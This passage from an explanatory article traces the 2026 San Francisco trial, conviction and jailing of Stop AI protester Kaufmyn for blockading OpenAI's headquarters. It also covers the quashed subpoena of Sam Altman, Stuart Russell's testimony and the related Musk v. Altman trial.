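Evangelista's hearing ended with a new trial date of 5 December, according to Levy. The day before, police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI's headquarters for apparently violating an order to stay away, and he was in jail without bond when the trial was due to start. The court postponed the trial again, to 29 January 2026.

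A judge quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF, which did not name the judge or give the day or the reasons. No other outlet seems to have reported the ruling. On 5 December, KQED still described the question as one for the trial judge, so the decision probably came that day or later. It is unclear whether the trial judge made the decision, as Evangelista had intended.

The most likely explanation, though only an inference, is that the judge did not consider Altman's testimony material while no court had allowed the necessity defence. When Kaufmyn appeared for trial, she told Gazetteer SF that she and her lawyers hoped to reissue the subpoena, and she tied Altman's appearance to winning permission to argue necessity. This would fit a finding that the request was premature. If the only problem had been the onstage delivery, the defence could have served Altman again without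 waiting for a ruling on necessity. The judge may also have thought that an expert could cover the same ground, or that the defendants mainly wanted publicity.

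## The 2026 trial without Altman

### Reaching a jury

KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported in December that the trial was set for January, but that date passed without a verdict. No outlet seems to have explained the delay. When the case reached a jury, Kaufmyn was the only defendant.

She told reporters that she had learned only the previous Thursday when to appear, which left Stop AI little time to publicise the trial. An hour before she was due in court, about 20 members, most of them in red, held a press conference on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came, though Kaufmyn thought "a lot of people" were probably watching the livestream. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety nonprofit Evitable, said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take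 direct, nonviolent action.

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to ask the court that day to allow a necessity defence, a more formal version of Krueger's argument. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge agreed and less if he refused. The verdict was announced on 9 June, so by her estimate the trial probably began in late May or early June, unless the court postponed it again after summoning her.

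### Altman, Russell and the necessity defence

Reporters have not said whether Kaufmyn's lawyers tried to reissue the subpoena, as she had hoped. Altman almost certainly did not testify, since reporters who covered the serving of the subpoena would very likely have reported his testimony. The lack of coverage is much weaker evidence that the defence never asked for him again. The December ruling received almost no coverage, and a second request could easily have failed unreported.

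The defence did have a well-known expert witness, Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned for years about uncontrolled AI. Kaufmyn mentioned Russell's testimony afterwards to a Gazetteer SF reporter for the article *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Nobody seems to have published what Russell told the jury or what limits, if any, Judge Michael Begert set.

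It is also unclear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. Russell's presence suggests that Begert allowed at least some evidence for it, since none of the four charges depends on how dangerous AI is. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* ("The first in the world", 2026) reported that the jury was not convinced that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. This may mean that the jury weighed the defence and rejected it, but ynet was working from American and British reports two months later, and a journalist could describe any guilty verdict in those words.

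Begert may instead have heard Russell and then refused to instruct the jury on necessity because the defence had too little evidence on another part of the test. The ruling in Wayne Hsiung's case, only weeks old, gave him a precedent for refusing. Hoodline (2026) expected activists to watch that ruling closely. The ruling also gave Mishaan the argument that Kaufmyn had honestly mistaken what the law allowed. Russell could have supported that argument a little by showing that her fear was sincere.

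The jury therefore probably heard that Kaufmyn acted to prevent a catastrophe. It is not known whether Begert told jurors they could acquit her for that reason.

### *Musk v. Altman*

That spring Russell also testified in federal court in Oakland, where Elon Musk was suing Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman. Musk claimed they had betrayed the nonprofit he had helped found and fund. Before Russell took the stand, OpenAI's lawyers asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to keep him from discussing extinction or catastrophe, and on 30 April she agreed.

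Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, objected that the risk was real and that "we all could die because of AI". The judge replied that Musk was building an AI company of his own despite those risks. She said she had ruled as she did because the case concerned a charity's obligations. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to NTD. She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

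Russell testified on 4 May as Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). He charged $5,000 an hour. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reported that he listed racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbot users whose emotional attachments ended in psychosis as risks of AI. He came about as close to discussing extinction as he could when he said that the first company to build AGI would gain a very big advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reported blunter testimony from him, including on extinction, in material that came out during the case, but it is unclear whether the jurors heard it.

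The jurors did hear from Musk that AI could solve all diseases and make everyone wealthy but "could also kill everyone". He predicted that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. He asserted the danger without explaining it, and the judge's limits affected him less than the expert, who could have explained it.

Altman also testified, as a defendant in a dispute about his own conduct. But the judge had excluded the danger of AI from that trial, and this was the subject Stop AI wanted to ask him about. Kaufmyn's trial was a better place to raise it, because a necessity defence would have made it relevant to the verdict.

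The Oakland jury found that Musk had sued too late, as Bennett and Holmes reported in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May. The jurors had deliberated for less than two hours. A photograph by Cull (2026) shows Stop AI protesters talking to reporters outside the courthouse that day, where the trial had drawn more press than the group could attract to City Hall.

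### The verdict

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts, and District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced the conviction on 9 June. Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Michael Foley, who prosecuted the case, said the jurors had "stayed focused on the facts of the case and the governing law".

Jenkins read a lot into the verdict. None of the four offences requires proof that anyone was in danger, and her statement did not identify anyone the protest had put at risk. A chained door could trap people in a fire, and OpenAI's call to 911 suggests someone may have been in the building that Saturday. But the San Francisco District Attorney's Office did not mention this in its summary of the evidence.

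The announcement also overstated Kaufmyn's part in the blockade. It opened by saying she was convicted of placing a chain and locking the headquarters, but Reichstadter locked the door. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) reported the prosecutors' narrower claim that she had "helped chain shut" the entrance.

Kaufmyn said that the verdict surprised her "given the testimony we had from" Russell. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she told Gazetteer SF. She seems to have concluded that the jurors did not believe him or did not care, but they could have believed everything he said and still convicted her, because she had lawful ways to protest and admitted what she had done. If Begert did not let them consider necessity, Russell's warnings gave them no legal grounds to acquit her. No juror seems to have explained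 the verdict publicly.

Mishaan said that Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". No report has given Begert's own reasons. The most likely explanation is section 602.1 of the Penal Code, which exempts people on the premises who are engaged in activity that the state or federal constitution protects. The dismissal was a partial win for free speech and had nothing to do with whether AI might kill everyone. Kaufmyn's convictions for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse stood.

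### The sentence and the other two defendants

Before the trial, Kaufmyn had guessed that a conviction would lead to about 30 days in jail. Begert's court sentenced her to 14 days. Mishaan said each day in jail would count as two, so Kaufmyn would serve seven, starting on 14 August. She also owed fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

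Twenty yards would still leave her within shouting distance. Mishaan still planned to challenge the order at the next court date. No report gives the result or mentions an appeal against the conviction. Misdemeanour appeals go to a division of the same Superior Court and rarely make the news, so Kaufmyn may have filed one unnoticed. If she did, the ruling in Hsiung's case could help her challenge the remaining business-trespass conviction, provided that she had asked to argue an honest mistake about the law and Begert had wrongly refused.

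Kaufmyn announced the sentence at another press conference outside City Hall, to a crowd of about 20. She said that Stop AI had already begun shifting its attention from AI executives to politicians, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over the city's supervisors, starting with the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from City College and who had once come to her divorce party. A prosecutor would have said that such lobbying was a lawful alternative she had all along, though she might have answered that a city board could do little about superintelligence.

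Reichstadter was out of jail by the time Kaufmyn's trial began. He spoke at the first press conference, at times close to tears, and called for an immediate ban on AI development. No report gives the outcome of the blockade charges against him or of the December arrest, or explains why he did not stand trial with her.

Kirchner was still missing. When a reporter asked about him, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and begged him to get in touch. "We're worried about you and we really care about you," she said. There are no reports that police found him or that prosecutors dropped his case.

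### The first person jailed

Kaufmyn's week in jail attracted far more attention than her trial. The Guardian covered it on 16 August, followed two days later by ynet, International Business Times UK (*Regain Your Humanity*, 2026) and the Middle Eastern site Al Bawaba (*First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026). Democracy Now! interviewed her by phone from the county jail. The Human Rights Research Center condemned her imprisonment in *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) and reported that supporters were calling her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk".

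A 69-year-old retired teacher going to jail over AI made a simpler story than a dispute about misdemeanours, and editors could call her the first person to do so, though most outlets hedged with "believed to be". The claim is true only if it means the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI, because Reichstadter had already spent time in jail while awaiting trial.

The political argument over AI had also grown by August, and Kaufmyn's jail term fitted into it. Khan mentioned that Senator Bernie Sanders had urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, that more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers had called for international coordination to slow it, and that police had arrested 13 student protesters at a building in Washington that housed an OpenAI lobbying office.

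Some coverage was careless about the case. Democracy Now! and Khan both listed interfering with a business among the offences she was in jail for, although Begert had dismissed that count. Al Bawaba correctly listed only the other three, but wrote that she would serve about a week because of time already served. The reduction came from credit she would earn in jail. ynet reported that police had told the protesters to let employees into the building, which is doubtful because the offices were closed.

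Kaufmyn used the attention to make a broader case against AI than her lawyer had planned to make in court. She told Democracy Now! that AI systems "may kill all of us", but she spoke more about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. Remmelt Ellen had wanted the defence to cover such present harms, and Kaufmyn could discuss them from jail without a judge deciding what was relevant. She also said that technology executives knew the risks and carried on because they expected to be "uploaded and made immortal".

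She named Altman in the interview, but only as the head of the company whose doors she had blocked. Democracy Now!, Al Bawaba and Khan did not mention that lawyers had tried to make him testify.
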